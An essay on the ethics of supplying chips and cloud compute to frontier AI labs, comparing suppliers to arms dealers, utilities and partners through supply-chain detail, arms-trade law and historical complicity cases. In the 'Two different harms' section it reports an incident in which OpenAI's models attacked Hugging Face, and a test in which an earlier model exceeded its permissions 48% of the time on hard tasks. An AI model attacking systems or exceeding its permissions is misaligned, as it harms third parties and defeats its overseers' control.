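# Chip and Cloud Suppliers of Frontier AI: Arms Dealers, Utilities or Partners?

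## Who supplies frontier AI, and what they might be compared to

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time, and the work of building them. A small number of companies, known as AI labs, do that work. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. To train a model, a lab runs tens of thousands of specialised processors together, and it needs many more to serve the finished model to the public. Google designs its own processors. The other labs get nearly all of theirs from outside, often by renting them in a building that belongs to yet another company. The industry calls what they buy "compute", which means computing power, whether bought as chips or rented by the hour.

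Nvidia, the American company that dominates the AI chip market, took in $107.6 billion from data centers in the three months to 25 October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). That was about 93% of its revenue and more than twice its data center revenue a year earlier.

If frontier AI is as dangerous as some of its makers think, the firms that supply it may have to justify doing so. Critics compare these firms to arms dealers, while chip executives prefer a comparison with electric utilities. Several suppliers have also put billions into the labs they sell to, which suggests a third comparison, with business partners. Choosing among these comparisons requires knowing what each supplier sells, to whom, and how much it can see of what customers do with it.

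### The chain behind one model

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It told reporters that the training run was its largest so far, using more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). GPUs, or graphics processing units, are chips first designed for drawing images that also suit AI very well. Stargate is a $500 billion data-center program involving OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle and the investment firm SoftBank. It has three sites in Texas, but the research group Epoch AI's survey, *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), found that only the one at Abilene had working capacity and the other two were still being built. The run therefore almost certainly happened at Abilene, and the chips can be traced back from there.

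The chain starts in the Netherlands with ASML, which makes the lithography machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon. ASML is the only source of the machines needed for the most advanced chips, as *Computational Power and AI* (Vipra and West, 2023) pointed out. It sells to chip factories and learns about AI largely through them. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Jensen Huang* that if he could convince the factory of future demand, ASML would be convinced too. (Huang resigned on 12 November 2026, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026).) ASML stays involved with its machines after selling them because they need maintenance. By 2023 the Dutch government required ASML to get permission before it serviced or sent spare parts for certain machines in China.

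The most important factory is TSMC's, in Taiwan. TSMC makes chips to other companies' designs. Nvidia sends it a file with the circuit layout, and TSMC produces the processors and the switches that connect them. Patel cited an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that AI would take 60% of the output of one of TSMC's most advanced production lines in 2026 and 86% in 2027. TSMC therefore knows whose chip it is making and roughly what the chip is for. It leaves the chip's destination to Nvidia. The two firms have traded for nearly 30 years and, Huang said, have no legal contract, so they have no document that could set conditions on end use.

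TSMC mounts stacks of high-bandwidth memory next to each processor to feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make this memory. Nvidia's outstanding commitments to buy supplies and capacity had reached $390 billion by the end of October 2026, up from $279 billion three months earlier, and Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia attributed the rise mainly to multiyear memory deals. A memory maker sells to the chip designer and has no particular reason to know which lab will use its product, but it does know which industry it is serving. Huang recalled meeting Micron's managers years ago to tell them what AI was going to become, and said they invested heavily as a result.

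Nvidia is an odd case because it is formally far removed from OpenAI, yet it works closely with the lab and knows that the lab is the final user of its chips. Oracle was responsible for sourcing and operating the supercomputer at Abilene, according to an OpenAI spokesperson quoted in Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI and Oracle to deploy 64,000 GB200 GPUs at Stargate Abilene*. But Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, called the number of engineers Nvidia has assigned to the AI labs "insane", and said they often make a lab's software run twice as fast. *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026), an October post on Nvidia's own blog, quotes an OpenAI engineer who credits Nvidia's tools and documentation for making OpenAI's models so good at programming Nvidia chips. When Astra came out, Huang publicly congratulated OpenAI, named the chip system used to train it and said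 that 400,000 more GPUs were about to come online, as Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* reports.

Nvidia knows some of the companies that use its chips better than others. In the quarter to October, $60.1 billion of its data-center sales went to the giant cloud companies and $47.5 billion to smaller AI clouds, industrial firms and other enterprises. Huang told Patel that most of the Nvidia chips in the big clouds serve outside customers, and that the world now has tens of thousands of AI companies. Nvidia presumably has no direct contact with most of those companies and deals only with the clouds they rent from.

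Nvidia's rivals include Google, which designs chips called TPUs, and Amazon, which designs one called Trainium. Anthropic uses both heavily. AMD sells to OpenAI, which is also working on its own chip. In China, the main alternative is Huawei.

Assemblers, many of them in Taiwan, build the finished chips into racks. The kind of rack Huang named links 72 GPUs so that they work almost as one machine. Assemblers build to order and know the address they ship to, but little about what the machine will do.

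Crusoe built the data center at Abilene, on land that Lancium owns. It provides shelter, power and cooling to Oracle, which agreed to lease the site for 15 years, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Stargate secures $11.6 billion for mega data center*. Each of the eight buildings has room for up to 50,000 Nvidia chips, so Astra's training run would have filled a little over two of them. Crusoe cannot see what runs on the computers, but everyone involved has known since the start that they were for OpenAI.

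Oracle owns the chips at the Stargate site in Abilene and rents them to OpenAI. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the site's capital cost at $31.2 billion and the power available to its computers at 824 megawatts, as of November 2026. Companies in Oracle's position fall into two groups. The hyperscalers are the biggest cloud firms, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, though some lists include Oracle. The neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are younger and mainly rent out AI chips. Both know which customers they are billing. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that a cloud firm could probably use billing records and basic data on how the hardware is running to tell whether a customer is training a large model or running a finished one, and to measure how much compute the job consumed. Without access to the customer's own code and data, the firm could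 not tell what data went into the model or whether the lab had tested it for a particular danger.

OpenAI is the final user of the compute in this chain. It sells access to the resulting model, Astra, both directly and through the clouds of Amazon and Microsoft, so a cloud firm can both rent machines to OpenAI and sell access to the model produced on them.

A supplier further from the end user can see more of how its product is used than a closer one. Nvidia is two or three sales away from OpenAI but has engineers working on OpenAI's software, while Crusoe is much closer and sees only how much power is used.

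### Two different harms

People who worry about where the chips go are usually worried about one of two things, and it is easy to slide between them.

One is misuse by an adversary, in which a hostile state or a criminal group obtains chips that the seller or the government wanted to keep from it. Patel put a hypothetical version of this to Huang. Anthropic had just announced a model called Mythos Preview, which it was withholding from the public because the model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including every major operating system and browser. Patel asked whether it would threaten American security if the Chinese government had the chips to train such a model and run millions of copies. Huang answered that Mythos had needed only a fairly ordinary amount of computing, that China already had plenty of that, and that the way to prevent misuse was for researchers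 in both countries to talk.

The other harm comes from the labs themselves. They are lawful companies and the suppliers' best customers, and the fear is that they will build something they can't control, with catastrophic results for people who never agreed to the risk. A loss of control occurred on a small scale in July 2026, when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. The attack was nowhere near a catastrophe, but it happened without anyone smuggling a chip or lying on a form. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* calls the episode embarrassing and notes that Astra, the model that followed, is the first that OpenAI rates as having critical cybersecurity capability. OpenAI responded to the attack with a test of whether a model facing a hard or impossible task will exceed its permissions. An earlier model, without its usual safeguards, did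 so 48% of the time and Astra never did, according to OpenAI's announcement as quoted in The Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI*. OpenAI was testing its own product, so the result is weaker evidence than an independent test would provide.

A supplier may therefore need a separate answer for each harm. Against an adversary, the supplier and its government are on the same side, and the buyer is hiding something. Identity checks help, and export controls (laws that require a state licence to send certain goods abroad) already forbid some of the sales. These measures do little against the second harm. OpenAI would pass any identity check. To turn it away, a supplier would have to refuse a huge customer whose purchases are legal, based on a judgment about risk that no government has made for the supplier. A chip company could have a spotless record on smuggling without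 ever having considered the second harm.

The two worries can conflict. Patel argued for keeping chips from China so that American labs, with more compute, would reach dangerous capabilities first and could use their lead to patch the world's software. Huang disagreed about China but also wanted American chips at home in "abundance, mountains of it". Someone who mainly fears the labs would see that abundance as making the danger worse.

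### Blame, complicity and the duty to act

People ordinarily distinguish the main wrongdoer, who commits the wrong, from a contributor, who helps. If a gang breaks into a hospital's computers, the gang is the main wrongdoer, and whoever sold it the computing power is at most a contributor. Complicity is a contributor's share of responsibility for the wrong. Its degree depends on what the contributor knew, how much the harm depended on its help, and, more controversially, whether someone else would have supplied the same thing anyway.

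Being to blame is different from having a duty to act. Blame depends on what someone did and what they could have known, while a duty concerns what they should do next. If a chip reseller checks a buyer's papers carefully and is fooled by a good forgery, he isn't to blame for the first shipment. Once he learns the truth, he has a duty to stop the second, and he is to blame if he sends it anyway.

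A company can have duties even if it hasn't contributed to any harm. Airlines must check who their passengers are and keep certain people off the plane, and banks must keep records and watch for laundered money, because they are in a position to do so. Heim and colleagues use both examples when they argue that cloud firms should have legal obligations and ethical responsibilities of their own. Their argument rests on what a cloud firm can see and do, so it would be just as strong if every cloud firm had behaved perfectly up to now.

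The distinction matters most for the second harm, because it is unclear whether the labs are doing anything wrong for suppliers to be complicit in. One view is that exposing millions of people to a serious risk without their consent wrongs them even if no harm follows. On that view, the labs may already be wrongdoers and their suppliers accomplices. Another view is that the labs are taking a reasonable risk for large benefits. Suppliers would then not be complicit, though one that saw a lab doing something reckless might still have to act. Part of the dispute over suppliers therefore depends on whether the labs themselves are acting wrongly.

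### Three comparisons

All three comparisons came up in that interview. Patel quoted Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who likened selling chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing had made the casings. Huang called the comparison "lunacy". When Patel insisted that compute enables a kind of weapon, Huang replied that one might as well say the same of electricity. Earlier, Huang had said he was delighted to invest in OpenAI and Anthropic and help them grow.

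| Comparison | What it takes the supplier to be | What duties would follow |
|---|---|---|
| Arms dealer | A seller of dangerous goods, whose buyers' purposes matter | Find out who the final user is and what they intend; refuse some sales that the law allows |
| Neutral utility | A provider of a general input on equal terms | Serve every lawful customer alike; leave judgments about use to the state; obey its rules |
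| Co-venturer | A partner with a share in the customer's plans and profits | Answer for the venture's risks alongside the lab; use its influence to reduce them |

None of these comparisons fits a whole company neatly. By Huang's account, Nvidia behaves like a utility in that it sets a price, fills orders roughly in the sequence they arrive, and doesn't auction scarce chips. But he also said that Nvidia makes sure American labs hear about new chips first and get the first chance to buy them, and that it will invest in those labs if they are short of money, which power companies don't usually do.

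Google is even harder to classify. It designs TPUs, rents them out through its cloud and uses them to build Gemini. It has also invested heavily in Anthropic, which, according to Huang, used Google's compute in return. Google looks something like a utility when it rents chips to an unrelated company, and is closer to a partner with Anthropic. With Gemini, the supplier and the lab are the same company, so there is no separate customer whose wrongdoing Google could be complicit in. Heim and colleagues saw that this might create a loophole, and wanted their rules to apply in full to a company that supplies compute to itself.

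## Arms sellers and responsibility for end use

The arms dealer comparison is the oldest of the three and draws on the most developed rules. Governments have long decided which weapons may be exported, and a few philosophers have asked what sellers owe beyond obeying those decisions. Both care most about end use, meaning what the final holder does with a weapon, regardless of what the first buyer promised.

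### The treaty and the paperwork

The main international agreement on arms sales is *The Arms Trade Treaty* (United Nations, 2013), which came into force on 24 December 2014, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Arms Trade Treaty*. It covers eight categories of conventional weapon, from battle tanks and warships to small arms, plus ammunition and some components, but not AI chips. The treaty binds the states that have joined it and places no direct duty on arms companies. The United States, where Nvidia is based, never ratified it.

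Article 6 of the Arms Trade Treaty forbids a state from approving a transfer if it knows at the time that the weapons would be used for genocide, crimes against humanity, attacks on civilians or other war crimes. This knowledge is hard to prove, because buyers rarely disclose such plans and a government that avoids finding out can claim it didn't know.

Article 7 therefore requires a state, before approving any export that Article 6 allows, to assess the risk that the weapons could undermine peace and security, or help someone commit a serious violation of human rights or the laws of war, an act of terrorism or an organised crime. The state must also consider measures that could reduce the risk, such as a joint program with the buyer's government. If an "overriding risk" remains, it must refuse the export. The treaty doesn't define "overriding", so two governments can reach opposite decisions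 on the same evidence without either clearly breaking the treaty. If new information emerges after approval, the treaty only encourages the exporting state to reassess the export.

Article 11 covers diversion, when weapons reach someone the exporting state never approved. The exporting state must assess that risk beforehand. It can examine the companies involved, demand certificates and assurances, or refuse the sale. A state that discovers a diversion must act, for instance by warning other countries and opening an investigation.

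Exporters have three tools for controlling end use. An end-user certificate is a signed statement, usually from the buying government, of who will hold the weapons and for what purpose. It often comes with a re-export limit, a promise not to pass the weapons on without the exporter's consent. Under such a limit, Switzerland refused in 2022 to let Germany send Ukraine Swiss-made ammunition that Germany had bought long before the war. The third tool is the post-delivery check, in which officials from the exporting country visit to verify that the weapons are where they should be, instead of relying on the buyer's word. American embassy staff make such visits under a State Department program called Blue Lantern.

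### When selling weapons is wrong

In *Weapons, Security, & Oppression*, James Christensen argues against campaigners who want to abolish the arms trade. He reasons that everyone has a right to physical security, which governments have a duty to protect. Governments need weapons to do this, and some countries can't make their own, so somebody must be allowed to sell to them. Christensen sees no objection to private companies doing so for profit.

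The same right to security limits what companies may sell and to whom. Land mines and nerve gas kill people who are not legitimate targets, sometimes far from the battlefield or long after the war. Christensen argues that if nobody may use such a weapon, nobody may sell it. With ordinary weapons, the wrong depends on the buyer. A state that arms a regime which kills and tortures its own citizens makes those crimes easier and so becomes complicit in them. His example is Uzbekistan, which received large quantities of American weapons after the attacks of 11 September 2001, although the US State Department reported that torture there was systematic. The weapons gave the security forces tools and strengthened the regime against dissidents and any outsider who might intervene. By supplying them, America also showed the regime that it would go on cooperating however the regime treated its prisoners.

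Defenders of such sales reply that the sales protect people at home because the regime helps to fight terrorists. Christensen argues that this reply must meet four conditions. The sales must really improve security, the extra security must be something the state owes its citizens, there must be no acceptable alternative, and the means must be morally permissible. The last condition is the hardest to meet, since even a mother whose child will die without a new heart may not kill someone to get one. The argument that suppliers must give American labs all the compute they can use, so that America stays ahead of China, has the same form. It would have to meet at least the first three conditions, and the fourth as well if the labs are seriously wronging anyone.

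Sellers also argue that the buyer would get the weapons anyway. Christensen, in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, calls this the inconsequence argument. When Hong Kong police fired British-made tear gas at pro-democracy protesters in 2014, Philip Hammond, then Britain's foreign secretary, said the police could have bought it from the United States. Christensen replies that one more seller can push down the price, so that the regime buys more, that the seller's weapons may be better than the alternatives, and that a country that sells gives up its chance to persuade others not to. Huang's claim that China already has enough compute is the inconsequence argument applied to chips, and whether it holds depends on how many good chips China can make.

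Christensen also asks what a seller must do before the sale. He imagines an official who approves an arms sale to an oppressive state without looking at any evidence. The sale makes no difference to anyone, as the evidence would have shown, but Christensen still thinks the official did something wrong. Weapons are "other-affecting products", meaning that people buy them for their effect on somebody else, whereas they buy a pizza for its effect on themselves. When the buyer also has a record of brutality, the seller, unlike sellers of most other goods, should presume that the sale will badly hurt innocent people until the evidence shows otherwise.

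The presumption may have exceptions. *Arming the Outlaws* considers the argument that even an oppressive state can have legitimate security interests, because a worse neighbour may attack it and its citizens may be better off if it can fight back. But the same weapons work equally well against those citizens. The Conversation's *Can selling weapons to oppressive and violent states ever be justified* adds the risk of "leakage", where the buyer hands the weapons to someone else or looters empty its stockpiles in a crisis.

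### Does a licence excuse the seller?

An arms company criticised for a sale will usually point out that its government approved it. This defence has some merit, because governments have intelligence services and can be voted out, and few people would want a missile manufacturer to run its own foreign policy. The Strategy Bridge's *Ethics and Arms Sales* (2016) proposes that American policymakers judge a sale by applying the traditional tests of a just war to the buying state. They would consider whether it is likely to use force for the sake of a stable peace, with a reasonable chance of success, as a last resort and in proportion. A company's export department is badly placed to make any of these judgements.

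Christensen's position still leaves little room for the defence. He holds that the reasons that forbid a state to arm an oppressive regime also forbid its citizens, including arms companies, to do so. On his view, the company owes this duty to the people who might be shot or tortured, not to its own government, so it is hard to see how that government could release the company from it.

The licensing record is another reason for doubt. The British government had approved the sale of the tear gas. E-International Relations' *(Dis)Arming the Responsibility of Western Arms Producers* argues that Western states and companies have kept approving and exporting weapons despite a clear risk that the buyers would use them in serious human-rights violations. Alwishewa's doctoral thesis, *Responsibilities to Prevent*, finds that security and commercial interests routinely displace concern for people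 in conflict zones, and sets out the human-rights checks that the arms industry itself should carry out.

A licence is probably best treated as evidence, because it shows that officials looked at the sale and did not object. The strength of that evidence depends on what they looked at and whether they had an interest in approving the sale. Their approval does not excuse a company that knows something they don't, and a company whose engineers work alongside the customer may well learn such things first.

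President Trump cleared Nvidia to sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). That share gives the government a financial reason to approve the sales, so its approval is weak evidence that they are acceptable. The evidence is even weaker if the seller has also lobbied over the terms of the licence.

The defence barely applies to sales to American labs. No official has to weigh the risk of catastrophe before Oracle rents chips in Texas to OpenAI. Oracle can only say that nobody has forbidden the deal, which is a much weaker claim than saying that someone competent has examined and approved it.

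### Amodei's comparison and Huang's replies

Dario Amodei of Anthropic made the best-known arms comparison, the remark about North Korea and Boeing casings that Patel later put to Huang, in response to the H200 decision. He was speaking at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, where he also called the sales "crazy", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026). eWeek's *Davos 2026* (2026) gives the full remark and notes that it was awkward because Nvidia and Microsoft had announced plans two months earlier to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic between them. Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026) describes the target of the remark as Washington's decision to allow the sales, so Amodei was blaming the government that gave permission as well as the company that asked for it.

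Amodei gives his reasons in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from the same month. He considers chips and chipmaking tools the greatest bottleneck to very powerful AI. China is several years behind in producing the best chips in quantity, and he expects the decisive period to fall within those years. He therefore argues that selling chips now would help the Chinese Communist Party build a totalitarian state with AI, and possibly conquer other countries. Some defend the sales on the grounds that America wins if the world's AI runs on American hardware. Amodei's line about casings is a reply to them, since an American-made casing is no comfort if North Korea has the missile.

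When Huang dismissed the comparison as "lunacy" in April, Patel tried a comparison with enriched uranium instead, which also has good and bad uses. Huang called that "a lousy analogy" and returned to his proposal for talks with China, which he hoped would produce agreement on what not to use AI for. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, the blogger Zvi (2026), who discloses that he owns Nvidia shares, supports such talks but asks how anyone would verify the agreement once China had the capability. An arms exporter would ask the same, which is why post-delivery checks exist. Huang's proposal also partly supports his critics, because if the two countries need an agreement about how people use AI, end use matters. The disagreement is then over who should monitor it.

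In May, Huang gave a fuller answer to a class at Stanford, which Tom's Hardware quoted in *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons*. He said that a billion people have Nvidia GPUs and that he recommends them to his own family, but "I don't advocate atomic bombs to anybody."

This is right about the product, but it doesn't address Amodei's worry. He objects to selling AI chips to one buyer during a period of a few years. He doesn't object to the chips themselves, since his company runs on them, and he wants democratic governments to use AI for defence. The billion owners Huang mentions are also irrelevant, because most of them presumably have a single graphics card for playing games, and nobody could train a model like Astra on one.

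Amodei chose a poor example in nuclear weapons, though. Christensen puts them in a category of their own in a footnote. He thinks using them is surely wrong, so selling them is wrong unless the seller can be reasonably sure that the buyer will never fire them. But everyone expects a buyer of AI chips to use them, and mostly for harmless purposes. The comparison is also muddled, because the chip stands for both the bomb and its casing. Rifles or tear gas would have been a better example, since a decent police force may have them but a brutal one should not.

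### The argument from analogy

Without the bombs, the critics' argument goes like this:

1. Arms sellers answer for the foreseeable end use of what they sell.
2. AI chips resemble arms in the respects that make this true.
3. So chip sellers answer for the foreseeable end use of their chips.

The claim that arms sellers must answer for how their weapons are used is fairly secure if it means that they must find out who the buyer is, refuse some buyers, and act when they learn that weapons have been diverted. It is much less plausible if it means that they are to blame for every shot fired.

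The argument could fail at the claim that chips resemble arms. They are alike in many ways that don't matter, such as being expensive and subject to export controls. For the argument to work, chips must share whatever explains the arms seller's duties. Going by Christensen, that would be some mixture of a product meant for use against other people, a buyer likely to use it wrongly, and a seller who can't get it back afterwards.

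Even if chips turn out to lack these features, chip sellers could still have duties on other grounds, just as banks have duties that don't depend on money being a kind of weapon.

### How far chips resemble weapons

People buy weapons for their ability to injure and kill, whereas they buy AI chips to do a great deal of arithmetic quickly, and a large share of the uses are benign. An arms seller dealing with a doubtful regime must therefore assume the worst until the evidence improves, while a chip seller needn't presume against a sale to an unknown customer without a particular reason for suspicion. The chip seller must still respond to warning signs, which do occur. Huang has said that the Chinese military will avoid American AI technology, but Tom's Hardware cites public documents showing that Chinese universities with deep ties to the country's military industry acquired servers containing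 Nvidia's A100 chips.

Chip sales resemble arms sales much more closely when a sale is wrong because of who the buyer is. Christensen would keep ordinary rifles from Uzbekistan, but the same rifles could go to Norway without complaint. Similarly, an A100 that is unobjectionable in a hospital is alarming in a weapons laboratory. The arms exporter's routine of naming the final user, restricting resale and checking afterwards applies to such chip sales with little change.

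The Arms Trade Treaty covers components only when an exporter ships them in a form that lets the buyer assemble a listed weapon. It would cover a missile in kit form but not a general-purpose processor. An AI chip is even further from being a weapon component, because it never becomes part of the finished model. It is more like a machine in a weapons factory, though the comparison is imperfect because the customer also needs chips to run the finished model. Patel told Huang that a million copies of an AI hacker are much more dangerous than a thousand. Access to chips also limits what someone who has stolen a finished model can do with it.

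Enriched uranium is a better comparison for AI chips than Huang allowed, partly because Patel was wrong to say that "we" don't want to send it to other countries. Countries regularly trade it as reactor fuel, which contains only a few percent of the useful isotope, while bombs normally need around 90%. Exporters sell the fuel on condition that the buyer accepts inspections and uses it peacefully. Uranium has a large civilian market and is harmless in most hands but dangerous past a certain concentration and quantity, which is also a fair description of AI chips. However, inspectors can measure how enriched uranium is, whereas a chip looks the same whether it is training a translation model or a hacking model. The comparison therefore supports counting chips and checking where they are, but is less help in finding out what they are doing.

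A supplier's control after the sale depends on whether it sells chips or rents them out. Christensen compares ways of helping rebels who may later turn on civilians. A state that sent jets can recall them, but a state that sent rifles lost control of them on delivery. He notes that this would change only if someone invented weapons with a remote self-destruct. Nvidia is like the state that sent rifles. A cloud firm is closer to the state that sent jets, because its chips stay in its own building and it can cut the customer off. It can reasonably take more risk on a new customer than a chip seller can, but it has less excuse for continuing to serve that customer once there are signs of misuse.

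Cutting off a customer doesn't undo all the help a supplier has already given. Christensen points out that a state that has trained fighters can't "untrain" them. A model trained on rented chips is a file, so a customer who copied it before being cut off can take it to another cloud.

### When the customer is a lawful lab

The arguments so far for comparing chip and cloud suppliers to arms dealers depend on a buyer or thief with bad intentions, so they don't cover OpenAI training a model at Abilene.

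Christensen allows that many arms exporters may only foresee harm and not intend it. In his example, rebels destroy the weapons just after delivery. An exporter that only wanted to be paid still has what it wanted, so its plan never depended on anyone getting hurt, but the regime that bought the weapons has lost what it wanted, which was the means to frighten and hurt people. Now suppose a lab trains a powerful model that never harms anybody. The lab and its supplier both have what they hoped for, whereas a catastrophe would ruin their plans.

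The questions arms exporters ask are therefore mostly the wrong ones to ask about a lab. Nearly every harm listed in Article 7 is a violation or crime that somebody commits. The exception is the broad danger of undermining peace and security, which could in principle include an accident. The Strategy Bridge's test of right intention has the same weakness, because a lab that sincerely wants a good outcome would pass it even if it was likely to lose control of its model. A supplier worried about loss of control needs to know how competent and careful the lab is, and good intentions are poor evidence of either.

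Two parts of the ethics of arms sales fit AI suppliers more closely. One is leakage, where a well-meaning buyer loses control of what it bought. Christensen describes a legitimate but unstable government that badly needs weapons to defend itself but may fall to militants, who would then have the weapons. A responsible seller would have to ask whether the buyer can keep the weapons secure, as well as whether it can be trusted. This fits a lab quite well if the fear is that spies will steal its model. It fits less well when the model itself does something nobody wanted, as in the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, because the militants in Christensen's example intend harm and it is disputed whether an AI system can intend anything.

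The other is his rule about land mines and nerve gas, which doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Even a government with excellent reasons may not use nerve gas, because the gas drifts onto people who are not legitimate targets. Those who fear a catastrophe from AI expect it to spread in a similar way. If building such systems is wrong no matter who does it, then supplying chips for that purpose is wrong too, just as selling the gas is. But someone who thinks the labs are taking a reasonable risk will deny that building the systems is wrong. The ethics of arms sales can't settle that disagreement, so the comparison with arms dealers can extend a lab's guilt to its suppliers only after someone has shown on other grounds that the lab is guilty.

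## How past suppliers of technology and materials were judged

Most of the suppliers that courts and historians have judged for a customer's wrongdoing sold more ordinary products than weapons, such as insecticide, punch cards, instant film or painkillers. That makes them a better match for chip and cloud companies than arms dealers are. Their judges ranged from a military court that could impose death sentences to newspaper readers, so the cases aren't strictly precedents. But they can be compared by what each supplier knew and when, whether it adapted its product for the wrongful use, and whether it kept supplying after a warning.

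### Zyklon B

In March 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried Bruno Tesch, his deputy, Karl Weinbacher, and his senior technician, Joachim Drosihn, for supplying Zyklon B, a cyanide insecticide. The German army and the SS, which ran the concentration camps, used it against lice. At Auschwitz the SS also used it to murder about a million people, most of them Jews. Tesch's firm was the exclusive agent for Zyklon B east of the Elbe. It took the orders, and the manufacturers shipped the gas directly to customers.

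The case depended on whether the defendants knew the gas was being used to kill people. According to the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Zyklon B Case* (1947), the firm's former bookkeeper, Emil Sehm, testified that in autumn 1942 he found a report Tesch had dictated after a business trip. According to the report, army leaders told Tesch that burying the Jews they shot was becoming unhygienic and proposed using prussic acid instead. Tesch suggested killing them in an enclosed space, as his firm did with vermin, and offered to train the SS men. Sehm said he made a note of this but burned it the next day on a friend's advice. One stenographer remembered reading in a travel report that the gas could kill people, and another remembered Tesch telling her it was being used to do so. Tesch denied all of this.

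The prosecutor also relied on the size of the orders from Auschwitz, which was the firm's second-largest customer in 1942 and 1943 and was receiving nearly two tons a month by early 1944. He argued that a man as efficient as Tesch must have known about orders that large. Tesch's lawyer replied that supplying a material with legitimate uses was no war crime, and that a big camp needed a lot of delousing. Weinbacher's lawyer argued, more cleverly, that killing insects takes far more cyanide than killing people, so the gas for even a million murders would have been too small a share of the total for anyone to notice.

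The court convicted Tesch and Weinbacher without giving reasons, so nobody can be sure how much the volumes counted. The British hanged both men. The case against Weinbacher was weak. He ran the firm while Tesch travelled, which was up to 200 days a year. But the judge advocate, the lawyer who advised the court, pointed out that no document or conversation showed what Weinbacher knew. The court acquitted Drosihn. The judge advocate had said that Drosihn could not be guilty, whatever he knew, if he could neither influence nor prevent the shipments.

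Two years later, by contrast, an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted executives of the German chemical company IG Farben on a charge involving the same product. IG Farben owned 42.5% of Degesch, the company that marketed Zyklon B. Three of the defendants sat on Degesch's board of eleven, one of them as chairman. The Nuernberg Military Tribunal found that the board seldom met and that the reports it received were "not very enlightening". It accepted that Degesch had supplied the SS with large quantities of gas and that the SS had used it for mass murder. But it held that neither the volume nor the destination proved that anyone knew about the murders, because crowded and dirty camps obviously need insecticide.

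BASF, one of the companies that succeeded IG Farben, says in *Chemical Warfare Agents and Zyklon B* that sales were not significantly higher after the gassings at Auschwitz began than before. BASF has an interest in saying so, because one of the three board members later ran the company. But the claim fits what Weinbacher's lawyer said about quantities.

The main difference between Tesch and the IG Farben executives was therefore evidence from inside the firm. Former employees said that Tesch had written or spoken about the killing, and nobody said the same of the executives. Weinbacher's conviction is harder to explain, and the Nuremberg judges might well have acquitted him.

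Gerhard Peters, the manager of Degesch, admitted that in the summer of 1943 an SS officer named Kurt Gerstein had sworn him to secrecy, on pain of death, and told him about the extermination program. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *German Faces Trial for Supplying Gas to Nazi Extermination Camp* says that he then supplied at least another 4,000 pounds of gas. German courts convicted him several times, once sentencing him to six years, but in May 1955 a court let him go. The prosecutor himself had asked for an acquittal, citing a "lack of unassailable proof" about the shipments to Auschwitz, as JTA's *Prosecutor Asks Acquittal of Nazi Who Supplied Gas to Kill Jews* (1955) reported. Peters knew more than anyone at IG Farben and kept selling, but the court also wanted proof of what had happened to his particular gas.

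None of these verdicts rested on a change to the product. Zyklon B normally contained an irritant that warned people of a leak, but from August 1942 the factory at Dessau delivered some without it. The French history site PHDN attributes this to a shortage of the irritant rather than to a change made for the gas chambers.

The argument about quantities applies to AI chips too, but partly in reverse. Gas used for murder could go unnoticed among delousing supplies because murder required less of it. Training a frontier model takes far more compute than ordinary work, so a cloud firm can hardly miss it. Running a stolen or misused model can take much less, and would be easier to miss in the billing records.

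### Sellers who disguised their exports

Frans van Anraat, a Dutch trader, sold Iraq more than 1,100 tons of thiodiglycol between 1984 and 1988. Thiodiglycol is used in the textile industry, but it can also be turned into mustard gas in a single reaction. Saddam Hussein's government dropped mustard gas on Iranian soldiers and civilians and on Kurdish villages. An attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja in March 1988 killed thousands.

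Van Anraat said he thought the thiodiglycol was for textiles. The Dutch supreme court's judgment, Hoge Raad (2009), sets out why the lower court didn't believe him. An expert testified that investigators had found no factory in Iraq equipped to make textile dye or printing ink. Another witness, who had been in charge of quality control for Iraq's mustard gas, said that tons of thiodiglycol could have only one use. Van Anraat's Japanese business partner testified that their suppliers had explained from the start that such chemicals could become poison gas, and that van Anraat seemed to know already. He had also asked the partner to keep quiet about Iraq. Telexes between the companies showed attempts to disguise what the goods were and where they were going.

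A product with benign uses in general can therefore have none for a particular buyer. Van Anraat supplied Iraq with the same unmodified chemical that a textile mill would buy. The court convicted him because of what he knew about the customer and his efforts to conceal it.

His partner's evidence suggested that he knew from 1984, but the finding that survived appeal was that he knew "at least from 1986 on", according to *Supreme Court of The Netherlands* by NJCM, a Dutch human-rights lawyers' group. That was early enough for the charges, which covered attacks in 1987 and 1988. The courts acquitted him of complicity in genocide because nobody could show that he knew Iraq meant to destroy the Kurds as a group.

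His lawyers also disputed causation. The appeal court found that he had supplied at least 38% of Iraq's thiodiglycol between 1980 and 1988 and all of it from 1985, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Van Anraat v. the Netherlands* (2010). Under Dutch law, an accessory need only have made the crime easier, according to the International Crimes Database's *Public Prosecutor v. Frans Cornelis Adrianus van Anraat*. Dawn reported that the trial judge had already told him it was no defence that the attacks would have happened anyway. The appeal court thought his conduct was worse because he kept supplying after most other sellers had pulled out under international pressure.

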